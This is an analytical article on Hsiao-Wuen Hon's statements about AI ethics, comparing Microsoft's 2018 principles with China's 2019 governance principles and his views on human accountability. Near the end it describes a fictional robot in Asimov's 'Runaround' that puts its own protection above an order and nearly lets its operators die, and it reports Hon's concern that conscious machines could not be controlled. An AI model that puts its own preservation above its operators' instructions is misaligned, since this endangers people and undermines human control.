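# Hsiao-Wuen Hon on AI Ethics and Responsible AI in Chinese Public Discourse

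## Hon's role at Microsoft and the company's six AI principles

Hsiao-Wuen Hon (洪小文) is a speech scientist who headed Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, from 2007 to 2021. From October 2015 he also chaired the company's Asia-Pacific R&D Group, which handles its research and development strategy for the region. He held both posts in January 2018, when Microsoft published six principles for artificial intelligence, and still held them in June 2019, when a Chinese government committee published eight of its own. That made him an obvious person to present the company's thinking on AI ethics in Chinese public discussion. It is hard to judge how far he did so, partly because at least one article about him includes company language alongside his own.

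### Career

Hon earned his first degree at National Taiwan University and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, under the Turing Award winner Raj Reddy. He worked on a Chinese dictation kit at Apple, according to Microsoft's profile of him, and joined Microsoft in 1995, where he led the division that shipped its Speech Server. According to a biography accompanying his talk *Welcome and Microsoft Research Asia Update* (2014), he joined the Beijing laboratory in 2004 as a deputy managing director. From 2005 to 2007 he also ran a centre that developed Microsoft's search engine for the region. The October 2015 date for his chairmanship comes from the *Board of Directors* page of Ambarella, a chip company on whose board he sits.

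Hon gave up these posts one at a time. On 27 July 2021 Microsoft announced in Chinese that the systems researcher Lidong Zhou would take over the laboratory, while Hon stayed on as chairman of the Asia-Pacific group. Liu (2021), in *Microsoft Research Asia Promotes Scientist Zhou Lidong to President*, reported the appointment the same day, and Microsoft Research put Hon's time in charge at 14 years. The end of his chairmanship is less well documented. *Dr. Yongdong Wang*, Microsoft's profile of his successor, says Wang became chairman in 2022 but gives no month. Fintool's *Hsiao-Wuen Hon*, a second-hand source that draws on Ambarella's 2025 proxy statement, dates Hon's retirement from Microsoft to 2023, which fits the 28-year career in Microsoft's own profile. The company now lists him as "Emeritus Researcher", for example beside the video *Hsiao-Wuen Hon introduces Microsoft Research Asia's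 symposium*. He was therefore still head of the laboratory when he made any remarks dated 2018 or 2019, but no longer held that post by 2022.

### Where the six principles came from

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made an early attempt at a list of AI principles in a June 2016 essay for the online magazine Slate. ASU News' *In the news* (2016) gives the essay's title as "The Partnership of the Future" and describes it as a framework for relations between people and AI. In *Our approach to responsible AI* (2020), Microsoft wrote that its 2016 principles had evolved into the six of 2018.

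Between the two lists, Microsoft formed a committee called Aether, which originally stood for AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research. Microsoft dated the committee's founding to 2016 in the 2020 document, but in a later account it gave 2017 and added that Aether had helped to craft the principles. The later date seems more likely, since the company was still calling the committee new in early 2018.

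Smith and Shum (2018) announced the six principles on 17 January 2018 in *The Future Computed*, a blog post by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its head of AI research, Harry Shum. Microsoft released a book of the same title with the post. Shum had been a founding member of Hon's Beijing laboratory. In their foreword to the book (Microsoft, 2018), Smith and Shum argued that ethical principles and good practice would not be enough without law. They proposed agreement on principles, followed by best practices and then legislation, within two decades at most.

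The chapter on the principles is fairly concrete about what each requires.

- **Fairness** means treating people in similar situations alike. The book's example is a model that gives loan applicants a 70 percent risk of default. The figure may be exactly right, yet a loan officer who reads it as "bad risk" and refuses everyone with that score turns away the three in ten who would have repaid.
- **Reliability and safety** means that a system works as intended, including in conditions its designers did not expect. One research model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than others. They do, because hospitals treat them faster, and a hospital that followed the model might have sent them home.
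- **Privacy and security** covers both lawful handling of data and defence against theft. A company should, for example, keep a record of when it collected a customer's data and on what terms.
- **Inclusiveness** asks designers to look for barriers that shut people out. Live speech-to-text for people with impaired hearing, a product of Hon's own field, is among the examples.
- **Transparency** means that people can understand how a system contributed to a decision. Publishing the code of a deep neural network rarely achieves this, so developers might use a simpler model where one will do.
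- **Accountability** places responsibility on the people who design and deploy a system. An internal review board such as Aether is one way to exercise it.

Microsoft treated transparency and accountability as the foundation for the other four.

In April 2018 Ralph Haupter, then president of Microsoft Asia, explained all six principles to Asian readers in an essay, *AI is built on trust*, and referred them to the book for more. He moved privacy to the top of the list, having just argued that AI can only reach its potential by collecting and sharing data at massive scale. The essay shows that Microsoft was promoting the principles in the region within three months, but it does not mention Hon.

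### Who is accountable

No other principle changed its wording as much as accountability, and the changes bear on how to read Hon.

In a 2016 essay, Nadella called for "algorithmic accountability so that humans can undo unintended harm", as quoted by 9News. Engineers would build this into a machine so that people could catch and reverse what it had done. MIT Technology Review linked the phrase to software whose workings people can inspect. The magazine called the concern noble but late, because algorithms were already shaping daily life.

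By May 2017 Nadella had changed his wording. Fortune (2017) quoted him on "accountability for the algorithms we create", which places accountability on the company rather than the algorithm. The 2018 book went further, stating that those who design and deploy AI systems "must be accountable for how their systems operate". Haupter repeated that sentence almost word for word. In July 2018, at the RISE technology conference in Hong Kong, Smith added that computers must stay accountable to people, and that the people who design them must stay accountable to the rest of society under law (Microsoft, *5 takeaways from Brad Smith's speech at the RISE conference*).

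The older phrase, "algorithmic accountability", then reappeared in Microsoft's *The art of augmentation*, an English-language feature about Hon. The feature is undated, but its mentions of a 2019 insurance product and the laboratory's recent success at Mahjong suggest late 2019. Its list of the six principles ends with "AI systems should have algorithmic accountability".

The explanation may be mundane. The other five lines match section headings in the 2018 book that come with a short sentence, such as "AI systems should be understandable" or "AI systems should treat all people fairly." The accountability section has only a one-word heading. Anyone turning the book into a list would have needed a sixth sentence beginning "AI systems should", and Nadella's old phrase would have supplied it. This is a guess, but it assumes less than the idea that Microsoft changed its position in 2019. On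 its current page, *Principles and approach*, Microsoft states unambiguously that "People should be accountable for AI systems."

The difference matters when something goes wrong, such as when a bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan. If the requirement is algorithmic accountability, the bank can log, explain and reverse the decision and fairly claim to have complied, even if nobody has answered for the mistake. If people must be accountable, the log is useful evidence, but somebody who built the model or chose to use it still has to answer for the mistake. A company can adopt both requirements.

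The list in the feature is company text, outside any quotation from Hon, so it would be a mistake to cite "algorithmic accountability" as his own phrase. The writer does report his view that people are responsible for how AI is developed and applied, which is closer to the book's wording.

### What computers should do

Hon did repeat other company language in that feature. He argued that AI cannot advance unless society trusts it, and that to gain that trust, researchers and policymakers must ask "what computers should do" as well as what they can do.

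Smith and Shum had used the same contrast in the January 2018 foreword, just after asking whether programmers might one day swear a Hippocratic oath. Nadella repeated it to a much larger audience that May when he opened Build, Microsoft's developer conference. Lerman (2018) reported in *Data privacy must be protected, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella tells technologists* that he applied it to cybersecurity, AI and above all privacy, a few weeks before the European Union's new data protection rules took effect. ChannelWeb's *Microsoft's CEO* reported that he then turned immediately to the ethics board Microsoft had formed internally.

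Hon's version therefore came well over a year after the line had become part of Microsoft's public message. Haupter had also already built his whole essay on the link to trust. The quotation is good evidence that Hon endorsed the company's position in a company publication, but weak evidence that he thought independently about the subject. Because the feature is in English, it cannot show what he told Chinese audiences.

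### China's eight principles of 2019

On 17 June 2019, a Chinese expert committee on AI governance issued eight principles for "responsible" AI. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee that March, with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as chair. The principles are available in Chinese as *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) and in English as *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on a government policy site run by China Daily.

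| Microsoft, 2018 | Chinese committee, 2019 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness and justice | The committee adds equality of opportunity |
| Reliability and safety | Safety and controllability | The committee makes human control an aim in its own right |
| Transparency | Safety and controllability | For Microsoft a foundation of the other principles, for the committee one property of a safe system |
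| Privacy and security | Respect for privacy | The committee calls for a way to withdraw consent |
| Inclusiveness | Inclusion and sharing | Microsoft dwells on disability, the committee on regional gaps, the environment and monopoly |
| Accountability | Shared responsibility | The committee gives duties to users as well as developers |
| No counterpart | Harmony and friendliness; open collaboration; agile governance | |

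The Chinese document mentions all six of Microsoft's subjects, but the committee and Microsoft disagreed on some points. Under inclusion, the committee wanted to prevent monopolies of data and platforms. Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in the matter, had written that existing competition law could probably deal with such concerns.

Microsoft and the committee also assigned responsibility differently. Microsoft named the people who design and deploy a system. The committee named developers, users and 受用者, roughly those on the receiving end. New America translates this last term as "beneficiaries", while the official English version replaces it with the broader "relevant parties". Assigning responsibility this widely might cover a user who abuses a sound product, but it might also make it easier for a developer to blame someone else.

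The committee's opening principle calls for avoiding misuse of AI and forbids abuse and malicious use. None of Microsoft's six principles specifically addresses misuse. Smith and Shum warned in their foreword that some people would use AI to cause harm, but they left the remedy to future laws. This gap is relevant to Hon because the late-2019 feature describes him as more worried about the motives of the people behind the technology than about machines going rogue.

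Microsoft could have influenced the Chinese text, since the book appeared 17 months earlier and Haupter had been advertising it in Asia for over a year. But the two groups could also have produced similar lists independently by drawing on common ideas. Almost any committee asked to regulate a technology that makes decisions about people from their data would include fairness, privacy and safety. Microsoft itself presented its values as timeless, and its model for AI law was a set of privacy principles that a US government department had drawn up in 1973.

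The committee's principles also have a nearer source in those released by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on 25 May 2019, about three weeks earlier. According to the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), their lead drafter was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also sat on the government committee. The two documents contain similar sentences that have no counterpart in Microsoft's six principles. The Beijing document calls for continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, so that AI will always benefit society and nature. The committee's last principle calls for continuous research into the risks of more advanced AI, so that it will always benefit humanity.

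The committee's membership doesn't support the case that Microsoft influenced its work either. New America lists seven members, five from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two from the Chinese companies JD.com and Megvii. The only outside contributor it names is the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. Lee founded Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 1998 but left the company in 2005, more than a decade before it had any AI principles. The committee's own account of the drafting mentions online suggestions, repeated expert discussion and wide consultation, so Microsoft or Hon could have made a submission, but the account names neither.

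## What records of conferences and lectures in China show

Hon joined the Chinese debate through lectures and conferences, without a seat on a government committee. From about 2016 to 2019 he lectured at Tsinghua University in Beijing, appeared on the programme of the Boao Forum for Asia, a yearly meeting of officials and business leaders in Hainan, and opened a Microsoft conference in Shanghai. The surviving records of these events are mostly programmes and summaries, and none shows him presenting Microsoft's six principles. He made his fullest statement of these years about the harms of technology at a graduation ceremony in Pittsburgh, and it reached Chinese readers in translation.

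### Two talks on people and machines

Tsinghua's mathematics department published an account of a lecture by Hon, *微软全球资深副总裁洪小文博士做客清华* ("Microsoft's Dr Hsiao-Wuen Hon visits Tsinghua"), which dates it 21 April but gives no year. Hon showed the audience How-Old, a Microsoft website that guesses people's ages from photographs. Microsoft released the site at the end of April 2015, so the lecture took place in 2016 or later. The account also calls a set of Microsoft's image and speech services Project Oxford, a name the company dropped in spring 2016. The most likely date is therefore April 2016, though a university writer could easily have kept using the old name.

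Much of the lecture was about products, including the chatbot Xiaoice and the assistant Cortana. Hon then discussed whether AI might threaten people. According to the department's paraphrase, he argued that AI and big data shorten research, but that human intelligence shows in judgement and creativity, above all in forming new ideas where there are no data. He ended by proposing to rename AI "augmented intelligence", with the formula "Human+Machine=Superman".

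The danger he had in mind was a machine that rivals people. The account does not mention unfair treatment by AI systems or who would be accountable for it. It also does not mention privacy, although How-Old uses photographs that people upload.

Hon returned to creativity and judgement in *Co-Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence* (2016), a talk at his laboratory's annual conference, Computing in the 21st Century. In the abstract he added that people need to understand what AI can and cannot do "to ensure their appropriate use". This remark is closer to ethics than anything in the Tsinghua account. It fits what Microsoft later called reliability and safety, since people who know a model's limits are less likely to trust it where it fails. It does not address deliberate misuse by people who understand the tool. The abstract names no city, and the conference has also met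 in Japan, Korea and Singapore, so the talk is weak evidence of what Hon told a Chinese audience.

### Boao, 2017 to 2019

The Boao Forum's research institute writes briefs (简报) that paraphrase the speakers at conference sessions. Boao Forum for Asia's *2045 请回答* (2017) covers a round table on the evening of 25 March 2017, where executives and scientists imagined life in 2045. The brief lists Hon among 19 guests but attributes no remarks to him.

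Other guests discussed ethics at length. Liu Jiangfeng, chief executive of the phone maker Coolpad, wanted people to draw a clear ethical boundary before making any breakthrough in AI. He said some governments were already collecting biometric data on a large scale, and he expected privacy to keep shrinking. Ahmed Baladi, a partner in a law firm, saw no ethical problem on the companies' part if consumers shared their information voluntarily. Hu Song, who ran the technology company Haizhi, was frightened by the idea of controlling self-driving cars from the cloud and wanted to keep the AI separate from the physical controls. The novelist Hao Jingfang warned that a networked superintelligence could control people through their devices. Chen Gang, co-founder of the travel site Mafengwo, thought decisions should stay in the human brain.

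The brief includes no remarks by Hon, but this is little evidence that he didn't speak, because it includes remarks by only ten of the 19 guests. Those left out also include Tim Sweeney, the founder of Epic Games, and Kevin Kawasaki of the data company Palantir, who presumably spoke during the two-hour event in Hainan.

The following year's brief, *让人工智能“落地”* (roughly, "Putting AI to work", 2018), is more useful. The session took place on 11 April 2018, three months after Microsoft published its principles and in the same month as Haupter's essay about them. The brief includes two remarks by Hon.

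According to one brief, Hon saw no evidence that machines would soon surpass human intelligence. He argued that the definition of intelligence kept changing and that the test should be creativity, which people had and computers lacked. However powerful computers were, he said, people had written all their programs. The brief places these remarks directly after a warning from Dan Vahdat, founder of the British health company Medopad, that machines would overtake people unless the two merged, so Hon may have been answering him. In the brief's summary, Hon used the point about programs only to argue that computers cannot create. The summary does not mention accountability, although people who write every program might be expected to answer for what it does.

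He also said that AI could help every company to some degree by changing its products, bringing it closer to its customers, making it run better and stimulating its employees' creativity.

Other speakers raised privacy that morning. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech technology company iFlytek, spoke of AI helping more industries as long as it protected users' privacy. Shim Eun Soo of Samsung, which makes chips, said users worried about AI that ran in the cloud and proposed better chips as a remedy.

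In 2019 Hon's session matched Microsoft's principles much more closely. Boao Forum for Asia's *Conference Agenda* (2019) lists him for a televised panel on 26 March called "Data: An Untapped Bonanza", alongside executives from Apple, JD Digits, iFlytek and Samsung SDS and an official from the OECD. In the panel description, the organisers warned that the spread of data technology posed "tangible threats to personal privacy and information security" and asked what part law and government should play in protecting privacy.

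No brief or transcript of the panel has been found, and the forum's speaker page for Hon contains only a biography. The agenda shows what the organisers meant the panel to discuss, but it does not prove that Hon attended or said anything about privacy. Since this was a television session, a recording may exist, and it would be better evidence than all the other Boao documents.

### The World AI Conference of 2018

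Shanghai held its first World AI Conference in September 2018, and Microsoft (2018) used the occasion to announce a new branch of Hon's laboratory in the city and an AI centre run jointly with INESA, a state-owned company. In the press release, Hon talked about turning research into Microsoft products and demonstration projects in Shanghai and about training AI specialists, but not about ethics.

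Harry Shum, the head of AI research who had signed the foreword to Microsoft's 2018 book, spoke for the company at the conference. Qian (2018) reported in *Microsoft to Build AI Lab in Shanghai* that Shum wanted designers to start from the human standpoint and build AI that enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it. He also wanted engineers to work "under the guidance of everlasting universal values", which is close to the book's language about timeless values. Qian does not mention him listing the six principles.

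Chinese executives were at least as specific. The training company CDA数据分析师 (2018) collected several of the speeches in *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*. Pony Ma, chairman of Tencent, asked whether algorithms could become transparent and explainable, and whether a specific person must ultimately bear responsibility for an AI decision. He also said that Chinese criminals were already using AI to hide the spread of viruses and to target online fraud more precisely. Robin Li, chairman of Baidu, set out four ethical principles for an AI company, with safety and controllability at the top, and warned that linking data more widely could worsen privacy problems.

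These speeches show that speakers could raise AI ethics on stage in China in 2018, so the gap in Hon's record does not mean the subject was too awkward. Two of the country's best-known businessmen raised it at a conference where Shanghai's party secretary had just read out a letter from Xi Jinping. Pony Ma's question about responsibility was more pointed than anything in the records of Hon's conference appearances, although Ma did not answer it.

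Hon's laboratory held its own conference in Beijing that November. Microsoft's *2018年“二十一世纪的计算”学术研讨会暨微软教育峰会* (2018) lists him as a speaker, with a biography but no abstract. Butler Lampson, a Turing Award winner at Microsoft, wrote the abstract that dealt with regulation. He argued that people want control over their online data, which means knowing who has it, limiting how it is used and being able to change those limits later. This is a stricter standard than Baladi's at Boao, which seemed to require only consent at the moment of sharing. Lampson did not expect one set of rules for the whole world, but thought that common technical mechanisms could support different sets.

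### A graduation speech and a ten-minute opening

In May 2019 Hon spoke to computer science graduates at Carnegie Mellon, his old university. A Microsoft account on Chinese social media published the speech on 28 May in Chinese and English, under the title *洪小文博士在卡内基·梅隆大学 2019 毕业典礼上的演讲* (2019). Because the text is complete, it is better evidence of Hon's views than any of the conference summaries.

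He told the graduates that people had recently been discussing the negative side of technology, and named the invasion of privacy, the effect of fake news on society and the possible effect of AI on employment. He said computer scientists should therefore work with experts in other fields and with society at large, and reflect often on the consequences of their work. He added that whatever technology people in the field create will "reflect the values we hold". He also urged the graduates to study economics, philosophy and other subjects outside computing.

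If a technology reflects its makers' values, they cannot put all the blame on people who misuse it. This position on responsibility is a general one. Hon's graduation speech, which Microsoft translated for Chinese readers, did not mention the six principles, biased systems or explanations of automated decisions, and he did not say who should be held responsible when reflection fails.

Three months later Hon was in Shanghai for that year's Computing in the 21st Century, which Microsoft held together with the World AI Conference under the theme "AI for All". The invitation, Microsoft's *Computing in the 21st Century 2019* (2019), refers to "a sense of responsibility" to shape AI into something good for everyone. The phrase is not Hon's, since the invitation closes with the name of the conference chairman, Tie-Yan Liu.

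Hon had the first ten minutes of the afternoon. Microsoft's English agenda lists his slot as "Welcome and Opening", while the Chinese one, *2019年“二十一世纪的计算”学术研讨会* (2019), lists it as an opening speech (开场演讲). A greeting would fill most of that time. A guest speaker, Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, had 35 minutes for a talk on the responsible use of data.

### What Shum and Horvitz said

Two of Hon's colleagues discussed particular harms in China or for Chinese viewers. In December 2017, a month before Microsoft announced its principles, Shum gave an interview on the sidelines of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China. According to CGTN's *The bias of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that when someone searches for pictures of a "CEO" on an English-language search engine, there are "no women, and secondly there are no Asians". Shum's division included Bing, so he was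 criticising a kind of product he was responsible for. Nothing as concrete about fairness survives from Hon's conference appearances. But CGTN is a state broadcaster that mainly addresses foreign viewers, and its report is in English, so it is better evidence that Shum raised the issue in China than that he raised it with the Chinese public.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, clearly had Chinese viewers in mind in *On Responsibilities and Ethics with the Development and Fielding of AI* (2020), an interview with Chinese subtitles. He explained how bias hidden in data can lead to unfair decisions in health care and criminal justice. He worried about whether people understand why a system reached its conclusion, and about the threat new kinds of surveillance pose to civil liberties. He also said that automated military systems on opposing sides might interact in unexpected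 ways and escalate a conflict.

The interviewer asked Horvitz how Chinese companies could take part in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit he had helped to found. He replied that Baidu had been the first to join and invited others to apply. He then described Aether, the Microsoft ethics committee he led. He said the committee was four years old, which suggests it was founded in 2016 rather than 2017. Its six working groups covered the company's principles, although he did not name accountability among their subjects. A panel on sensitive uses advised Microsoft's leaders on whether to restrict technologies that could do serious damage.

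Horvitz may have recorded the interview for the second World Science and Technology Development Forum. A Chinese journal printed a discussion from that forum as *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* (2021) ("Recognising and responding to the ethical problems of emerging technologies"). Shum, a former Microsoft executive who was by then a professor at Tsinghua, moderated it. The guests included Horvitz, who was still a Microsoft executive, and Xue Lan, one of the most influential people in Chinese AI policy, who chaired the committee behind China's eight principles. Hon is not among the participants listed.

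His colleagues' jobs explain part of the contrast. Shum ran AI research for the whole company and had helped Horvitz set up Aether, while Hon ran a laboratory and a regional research group. Conference organisers who wanted Microsoft to speak on ethics would naturally have asked Shum or Horvitz. But Haupter, who ran the company's business in Asia, had explained all six principles in print, so explaining them was not limited to the people who worked on them.

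Horvitz called technology "neutral" and placed the ethical questions in how people decide to use it. Hon had taken a stronger position on this point, telling the graduates that technology carries the values of those who create it, which makes design an ethical matter too.

### How much weight a conference brief can bear

The 2018 Boao brief is reasonable evidence that Hon attended, doubted that machines would soon overtake people, and promoted AI to companies. It cannot establish his exact words, because it condenses his remarks and may also translate them. The moderator, Gina Smith, is an American writer, so Hon may have spoken English. The brief also garbles his title, printing the chairmanship of the Asia-Pacific group twice.

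The record also cannot show what Hon left out. The session lasted 75 minutes, so if the six panellists shared the time about evenly, he spoke for around ten minutes. His two recorded remarks come to roughly 150 Chinese characters, which take less than a minute to read aloud. He could have discussed privacy for several minutes without the record mentioning it.

The lists of main points at the top of the briefs are even riskier to rely on because they don't name the speakers. One item in the 2017 list is that people should draw ethical boundaries before any breakthrough and keep the speed of development under their control. The first half matches a remark by Liu Jiangfeng later in the brief, and the second half matches one by Chen Gang. Another item is that AI is unlikely to gain self-awareness, although Ben Goertzel of Hanson Robotics had argued on the same panel that machine consciousness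 was possible. Hon's presence on the guest list is not enough to attribute either item to him.

Translation can mislead even when the original survives. Horvitz spoke of technologies that might need to be "protected from general use", but the Chinese subtitle uses 滥用, which means abuse or misuse. A reader searching the Chinese text for his views on misuse would find a word he did not use at that point.

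### The Shanghai conference by 2026

It is unclear whether Hon spoke at the World AI Conference in 2020 or 2021, his last two years as head of the laboratory. By then, ethics had become a practical concern for Chinese companies. Xinmin Weekly (2020) reported a speech by Yin Qi, chief executive of the facial recognition company Megvii, who compared unresolved conflicts between AI, ethics and law to time bombs that could destroy a business. He said that when Megvii brought facial recognition to finance five years earlier, it found no industry standards or laws to follow. The company set up its own AI governance committee in July 2019.

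Governments later took a much larger part. Around the 2025 conference, the Chinese government proposed an international organisation, which Sixth Tone described in *As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight*. Yang et al. (2026) prepared *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report on the ethics of artificial superintelligence, for a forum on global governance at the 2026 conference. A United Nations entry from July 2026, *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, records both Guterres and Xi Jinping at the conference. Xi had only sent a letter in 2018. By July 2026, Hon had been retired from Microsoft for about three years.

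## What Hon said in interviews about responsibility, misuse and regulation

Hon was more forthcoming in interviews than at conferences. Microsoft published three of the interviews between about 2016 and late 2019. In all three he argued that a machine has no will of its own, so when it does harm, a person is responsible. In 2018 he added that the law should therefore regulate people. His argument is fairly sound on who should answer for harm but much weaker on what causes it, and the AI agents of 2026 have made that weakness more obvious.

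The first interview, by the Singaporean author Koh Buck Song in *Asia Vision Series*, is undated, but Koh mentioned that Microsoft had recently opened its chatbot-building tools to everyone, which points to 2016. The second is a podcast hosted by Gretchen Huizinga, which Microsoft Research (2018) released with a transcript. The third is the late-2019 feature that includes Microsoft's six principles. Koh and the feature's writer both paraphrased much of what Hon told them, so the podcast is the best guide to his own words.

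All three are in English. But Hon told Huizinga that he had given a talk on the co-evolution of artificial and human intelligence "particularly in China", so Chinese listeners had heard at least that part of his thinking. He was also due to give it at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan on 8 November 2016.

### AI+HI

Hon summed up how people and machines should work together as AI+HI, artificial intelligence plus human intelligence. He told Koh that the two were like halves of a brain, with computers as "the best-ever left brain", good at logic, and people supplying creativity, judgement and wisdom.

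Hon gave more of his reasoning in the podcast. He said people invent computers to do what they already know how to do, which frees them for harder problems. He also repeated a point he had made at Tsinghua, that human intelligence can work with very little data. Einstein had perhaps none, he said, when he hypothesised waves that modern instruments could barely detect a hundred years later. Hon said AI, by contrast, needs enormous amounts of data, and people have to come up with the algorithms for searching it.

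Hon admitted that his idea of intelligence had changed. He said people used to admire anyone who could memorise a lot or calculate quickly, but nobody now tries to compete with a calculator. He had moved house three years earlier and still didn't know his home phone number. This change makes creativity a weak reason for keeping people in charge, because machines might get good at that too. His second reason was that people are "the master" because they invented the machines. He saw no moral problem in saying so, since machines are not a form of life.

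### Why a harmful machine must have a person behind it

Hon told Huizinga that DNA drives people to survive, love their children and fight for resources, but that a machine has no life and no such drive. It does what people program it to do. He had told Koh that "a machine by itself is like a dead horse." If a machine does harmful things, he reasoned, a bad human designer must be behind it. He concluded that "we better regulate the human" and not worry about the machine.

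Huizinga suggested a different case, in which someone designs a machine for a good purpose and a person with bad intentions takes it over. "But still people," Hon replied, adding that everything, good or bad, came down to people.

That reply replaces the claim that a bad machine implies a bad designer with the weaker claim that it implies a bad person somewhere along the way, possibly a user. Neither of them brought up machines that do harm even though everyone involved means well.

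The argument leaves out that case because it is based on the assumption that harm requires a motive. A machine with no genes and no urge to survive probably won't resent anybody, but it could still malfunction.

Koh had asked who is to blame when things go wrong, and brought up Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In Asimov's fiction, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two laws. In Koh's paraphrase, Hon thought people had misunderstood the laws, because all laws apply to humans, and these govern how people behave towards machines. This is an odd reading of Asimov, whose laws are instructions to robots, but it makes sense as a point about real law. A court can't deter a robot with a fine, so someone has to build the rule into the robot and answer for it if it fails.

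Asimov's plots are less helpful to Hon. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium instead of collecting it. Its makers have strengthened its rule of self-protection, and one of its operators ordered it to fetch the selenium so casually that the order doesn't override that rule. The two men who need the selenium nearly die. Nobody in the story is malicious, and the robot protects itself even though it has no DNA.

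Hon also argued against building conscious machines. Koh reported that there was no proof anyone could program consciousness into a machine. In the late-2019 feature, Hon doubted that people should want to. "If something has consciousness, you cannot control it," he told Microsoft's writer. He saw no point in building a machine that fights its makers, though one might be interesting in a film.

Here Hon assumed that the builders would be sensible, but in his argument about harm he assumed that some are bad. He accepted that a person could program a machine to be malicious. Such a person might also build a machine that nobody can control, perhaps to get ahead of a rival. A machine may also be hard to control without being conscious.

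### The black box

Hon was franker about transparency than company spokesmen usually are. He said in the podcast that most AI was "a black box" that could solve "the what problem" but not "the why problem". A model might identify a probable tumour in a scan, for example, without showing the doctor what led to that result. He said researchers had made no significant progress on this.

Microsoft soon sounded more hopeful. In April 2019 Erez Barak, a senior director of product in its AI division, spoke at a conference in Seattle. GeekWire covered his talk in *How Microsoft is opening up AI’s ‘black box’* (2019).

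Hon treated the black box as a problem for researchers to work on. He didn't discuss whether a hospital should use such a model in the meantime, although Microsoft's 2018 book had advised developers to choose a simpler one where it would be good enough. After leaving Microsoft, Harry Shum discussed the subject more fully than Hon did in any surviving source. In a livestream about his reappointment at Tsinghua, he said people need to know the reasons behind a conclusion and shouldn't just accept a result that comes without context or explanation, according to Huanqiu's *要取信于人 AI得打开决策“黑箱”* ("To win people's trust, AI must open the black box of its decisions").

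The black box also complicates Hon's main argument. In the same answer he said that "the algorithms always come from us". Engineers do write the procedure that trains a model, but that procedure then adjusts millions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. Nobody wrote those numbers, which determine the result the doctor receives, and Hon had just said that nobody could explain the results. So there is a person behind the machine, but that person may not know what it has learned.

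### Privacy

Hon said very little about privacy. Koh, rather than Hon, wrote that people do not use technology they do not trust, and asked how anyone could then convince them to share even more about themselves. Koh answered that Microsoft's approach emphasises trustworthiness and respect for users' personal data.

In that interview, Hon himself talked about the benefits of collecting more data. He thought doctors could use information about patients' genes and habits to personalise their treatment. He also had high hopes for Xiaoice, the Microsoft chatbot that learned to talk by mining conversations on the Chinese internet. A quarter of its users had reportedly told it "I love you". "AI is like a guardian angel," Hon said. "It always looks after you." He did not mention that AI would need to know a great deal about people to do this.

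Privacy did not come up in the podcast. In the late-2019 feature, Hon argued that AI needs society's trust but did not connect this to personal data.

### Accountability, misuse and fairness

Accountability was Hon's main theme, yet he never worked out how to divide it. If a company trains a model, a hospital buys it and a doctor relies on it for a wrong diagnosis, Hon's position rules out blaming the model, but the company, the hospital and the doctor can still blame one another. Microsoft's book and the Chinese committee of 2019 had at least identified who was responsible.

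Hon gave misuse more prominence than Microsoft's six principles did. He told Koh that a malicious machine would reflect human morality, and told Huizinga that people must make sure "only the master" uses AI, and uses it in the right way. But a fraudster who controls a model is also its master, so limiting use to the master would not by itself prevent misuse. Hon did not describe an actual case of misuse, such as fraud or a faked video, in any of the interviews, or explain how to prevent one.

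Beyond the company's list of principles, nothing about fairness in how AI treats people has turned up in these interviews. Hon praised diversity and inclusion in both conversations. He told Koh that other people's dreams would benefit him as his might benefit them, and told Huizinga that research only advances if the whole field has the right mix of talent. He also liked the idea that people who weren't wealthy could have a digital assistant. These remarks are about who gets to build and use AI, so they belong with inclusiveness.

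Chinese readers may well have noticed that Hon said nothing about fairness or privacy. *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, by Zhang, Zhou and Zheng, used a statistical model to estimate which values the public cares about most in AI. Transparency ranked first and algorithmic fairness second, followed by job protection and responsibility. Information security attracted little concern, so Hon's silence on fairness probably mattered more to this public than his silence on privacy.

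### What he asked of regulation

In the three interviews, Hon made only one demand about regulation in his own words: "Regulate the human". The late-2019 feature counted him among many experts who wanted "a framework of ethical safeguards and regulations", but this is the writer's description. Hon did not say whether the rules should apply to designers, companies or users, whether governments should approve systems in advance or punish people afterwards, or whether a careless designer should be as liable as a malicious one. Smith and Shum had also been vague about the content of future laws, but they had at least proposed steps towards them.

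One of Hon's comparisons counts against his slogan. He told Koh that people should regard clever machines as they regard tractors, cars and airplanes, which are stronger or faster than humans. But governments inspect planes as well as license pilots, and they will ground a faulty model no matter how decent its engineers are.

Hon could reply that these rules bind the manufacturer, which is made up of people. That's true, but every law regulates people in that sense, so the slogan rules nothing out. It has a distinctive meaning only if regulators can ignore what the machine itself does, and they clearly can't do that with planes.

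More recent Chinese writing on AI law pays closer attention to the machine itself. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI legislation"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, traces many AI risks to a mismatch between ability (能) and wisdom (智). Its author wants rules that match a system's abilities to its wisdom and to the task. The author shares Hon's suspicion of fear and objects to strict regulation that treats all AI as one thing. But a regulator who followed this advice would have to examine what each system can do.

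### Harm without a bad designer

Unintended bias is the simplest counterexample to Hon's claim that a bad machine needs a bad human. A company with no wish to discriminate can train a hiring model on its past decisions, and the model can learn to prefer the kind of people the company used to hire. The pneumonia model in Microsoft's own book was also dangerous, though its makers meant no harm. A law aimed at bad intentions would not cover either model, but a law requiring tests might reveal the problem.

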